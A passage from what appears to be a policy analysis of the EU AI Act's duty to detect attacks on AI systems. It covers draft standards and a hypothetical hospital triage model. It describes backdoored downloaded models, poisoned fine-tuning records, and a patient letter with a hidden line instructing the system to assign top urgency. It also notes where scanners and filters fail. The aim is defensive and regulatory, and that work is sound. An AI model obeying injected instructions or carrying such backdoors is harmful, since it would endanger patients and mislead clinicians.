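The distinction between systems and models also creates a practical problem, because almost all research on detectors measures how well they work on models. There is no accepted way to convert a ROC-AUC of 0.9 into a level of security for a whole product. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would have to fill this gap, among others.

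Finally, Article 9 of the Act allows some risk to remain after providers have taken their measures, as long as this residual risk is acceptable. Whether an undetected backdoor is acceptable therefore depends on what it could do, which in turn depends on the system around the model.

### The draft European standard

prEN 18282, a draft standard from May 2026, is meant to turn Article 15(5) into practical instructions. It describes detection as a measure to "identify the occurrence or attempted occurrence of cybersecurity threats or attacks". During training, deployment or use, a provider can do this by monitoring the system, analysing its behaviour or data, or looking for departures from normal operation.

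This definition covers nearly all the methods researchers have tried, from clustering training data to watching for unusually confident output. It also covers a nurse noticing that a system keeps giving strange advice. It sets no minimum success rate.

The draft has a separate clause on detection for each of the five items in Article 15(5), as well as a clause on threats to generative AI. It also defines prompt injection, including injections hidden in a document or web page, which the Act does not. Its definition of data poisoning covers both training data and material a system retrieves while running.

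The document is short for so large a subject. It covers all five verbs in no more than about three pages for each kind of attack. The acceptance criteria for tests fill less than one page. That is enough room to list what a provider should consider, but hardly enough to specify an error rate for every combination of model, attack and use.

Two of the draft's principles cover cases where detection is too difficult. Under Principle 3, techniques are not equally mature for every type of system, so if one is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. According to Principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and following the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack. Together the principles come close to the broad reading of "where appropriate", because a provider may omit a detector but must give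 its reasons and use another measure.

The draft can still change. In Germany, the public had until 15 July 2026 to comment on it, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page about the draft from DIN, the national standards body. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard in January 2027. It will create the presumption of conformity only once the EU has also cited it in its Official Journal. As of October 2026, the only published harmonised standard for the Act concerned quality management.

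National members normally vote on a finished text after a comment period called the enquiry. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional, temporary measure that lets AI standards skip this vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. They would then address the comments in the next version. A detection clause could therefore appear unchanged in the first edition even if an engineer had pointed out during the enquiry that it was unworkable.

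### ETSI and NIST

ETSI, a third European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, and to analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, including changes that data poisoning might cause. An ordinary security team can do this. Such monitoring will reveal an attack that changes the system's visible behaviour, but not a backdoor that has yet to be triggered. Following EN 304 223 does not give a provider the presumption of conformity with Article 15.

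The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST gives engineers, regulators and lawyers common names for attacks, and describes the known defences and how they fail. It does not prescribe a level of detection. An assessor could use it to check whether a provider had left out an important attack, and as a warning against accepting a detector because of one good test.

Of these documents, the draft European standard comes closest to imposing an obligation, ETSI's requirements are the easiest to carry out, and NIST's taxonomy describes most openly how detectors fail.

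### Is a duty to detect premature?

Critics reasonably fear that a duty to detect attacks will produce paperwork instead of security. A provider could buy a scanner, run it once on a model and file the clean result as its detection measure. That result might be accurate but almost worthless if the scanner looks for fixed outputs and the attacker wants a subtler effect. Customers might even be worse off, because they would trust the model more.

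In a related criticism, Casarosa (2024) argues in *The risk of unreliable standards* that the Act's cybersecurity requirements lack detail, that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has too small a role, and that there is no timetable for updating the specifications the Commission may adopt when standards are missing. She concludes that certificates based on such rules will not give users a reason to trust the system.

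The final version of Article 15 covers adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, both of which usually happen after training. She therefore goes too far when she writes that the article deals only with training and ignores attacks on systems in use, such as copying a model by studying its answers. Her point about updates is stronger, because a list of accepted detectors would become outdated once attackers had read it. The draft standard does include a clause on when in a system's life new tests are needed.

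In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a standard lets providers replace detection with something easier, the public should be able to find out who argued for that and why.

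Supporters of a qualified duty can reply that most security law works this way. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to protect personal data with measures that match the risk. Few people would call it pointless just because it does not guarantee that no data will ever be stolen. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a way to apply the same idea to AI, with criteria for adjusting requirements, including those for cybersecurity, to how severe and uncertain the risks are. A detector too unreliable to justify selling one product might be a useful extra precaution in another.

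A legal duty to keep records could also make later detection possible. Hashes, training records and logs are cheap to keep and nearly impossible to recreate after an attack. Companies have little commercial reason to keep them for years, since most companies will never need them. Even if today's backdoor scanners turn out to be poor, a provider with good records can run a better scanner on the same data in 2029.

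The claim that the duty will increase investment is harder to assess because the duty does not apply yet. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* describes a July 2026 plan for the Commission and ENISA to build a testing platform for sectors including health, transport and finance. The platform would help providers that cannot afford their own tests. But it is a public programme separate from Article 15, so it is weak evidence that a legal duty makes companies spend more on detection.

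On balance, a qualified duty seems workable if assessors check what a measure achieves, not only whether it exists. The fear that companies will comply only on paper is most justified where nobody outside the company checks, and the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the purposes in Annex III. *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (2024) lists the diversity and complexity of AI systems among the main obstacles to compliance, and a single checklist will not overcome that. These arguments are easier to judge for a specific product.

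### A hospital triage system

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tunes it on 40,000 records from emergency departments and sells the result to hospitals. The system reads a nurse's notes and any letter from the patient's own doctor, then suggests an urgency level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). Annex III covers emergency triage, so Article 15 will apply to the company from December 2027. Medical device law may also apply, and could require an outside assessor.

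The company can detect some attacks well. If someone has replaced the model file, comparing it with the developer's signed hash will reveal the change. If someone has put false urgency levels into the 40,000 records, the company can compare each level with what happened to the patient. For example, if a patient marked 5 was in intensive care two hours later, the record is worth rechecking. This check is better than most general poison detectors because it uses independent facts about the correct urgency level. It will also find honest mistakes, which are worth correcting anyway, but it will miss poisoned records whose urgency levels are correct.

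A backdoor in the downloaded model is harder to find. Because the system has only five possible answers, the company can search for a trigger for each one in turn, much as researchers do with image classifiers, instead of considering every sentence a chatbot might write. This search might well find a short, fixed phrase that always produces a 5, but it might miss a trigger that depends on the meaning of the notes. If the backdoor dates from the original training, the company also has no clean version of the model for comparison.

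Filters can detect some crafted inputs but not all. A patient could add a line to a letter telling the system to assign level 1. A filter will catch crude attempts, especially because medical letters don't normally contain instructions to a computer. But it may miss a false symptom described in normal medical language, which would also fool a person.

The company has to rely on containment for attacks it cannot detect. A conventional program could set a minimum urgency for anyone with dangerously low blood oxygen or blood pressure, whatever the model suggests. The nurse could also record an urgency level before seeing the model's suggestion, and a doctor could review any case where the two differ by two or more levels. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of EU training material on data protection, recommends being ready to switch to a safe fallback model if a system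 behaves abnormally. Here the fallback could be the procedure nurses used before the system was introduced.

These measures leave gaps, though much smaller ones than if the model ordered the queue alone. For example, someone having a stroke may have normal blood oxygen and blood pressure, so that patient depends on the nurse noticing the symptoms. The nurse and the fixed rules could plausibly allow the company to comply even though nobody can certify that its model is clean. Without them, its product might be one of the systems that the JRC thinks cannot comply.

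An assessor could ask for the following evidence:

| Attack | What the company can detect | What it has to contain | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced or altered model file | Almost any change, if the developer signed the original | Theft of the developer's signing key | Signed hashes for every version in use |
| False records in the fine-tuning data | Urgency levels that conflict with what happened to the patient | Poison with correct levels | Sources of the records; number flagged and what reviewers found |
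| Backdoor in the downloaded model | Some short, fixed triggers | Triggers based on meaning; backdoors from the original training | Results on planted backdoors and clean models; tests of the minimum-urgency rule |
| Instructions hidden in a letter | Crude or familiar wording | False symptoms in normal language | Success rates of attackers who know the filter |
| Extraction of patient data | Unusual numbers or patterns of queries | Slow attacks through a real hospital account | Access limits; logs of a simulated attack |

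The assessor could fine-tune 20 copies of the model with different backdoors and 20 without any, mix them up, and ask the company to sort them. This would be the most informative test because the company could not prepare for it by writing a document. It is affordable for a model of that size, but not for the largest ones. If the company found 18 of the 20 backdoors, the assessor could be 95% confident that its true positive rate was above about 70% for backdoors of that kind. If it raised no false alarms on the 20 clean copies, its false positive rate could be as high as 14%.

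These numbers are modest, but they are much more useful than a statement that the company "uses a backdoor scanner". They would help the assessor decide how much protection the rest of the system must provide. If the company found only 4 of the 20, the assessor should give its scan almost no weight and examine the fixed rules and the nurse's role more closely.

### Reporting an attack that nobody has noticed

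Some laws require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Neither law's deadline starts until someone notices the incident.

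The definition of an incident can narrow the duty further. Under SB 53, unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A developer that finds a backdoor before it causes harm may therefore have nothing to report under that heading, although other developers would benefit from hearing about it.

The triage company is too small a developer for either American law to apply, but the AI Act has its own reporting rule for high-risk systems. The provider generally has to report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Separate reporting rules may apply if the system is a medical device. To meet the AI Act's rule, the company has to notice the harm and connect it to the software, but staff in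 a busy emergency department may blame one patient's long wait on bad luck or a tired nurse.

Suppose an attacker uses a backdoor on one patient a week and the hospital reviews a random 5% of its triage decisions. On average, it will take 20 attacks, over about 20 weeks, before a reviewer sees one. If the reviewer recognises the problem, the company can search its logs for earlier patients with similar notes and may be able to work out the trigger. The Act requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, so most of these cases should still be on record. If the hospital reviewed only 2% of decisions, the average wait would be about 50 weeks, and a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the records of the first half of the attacks.
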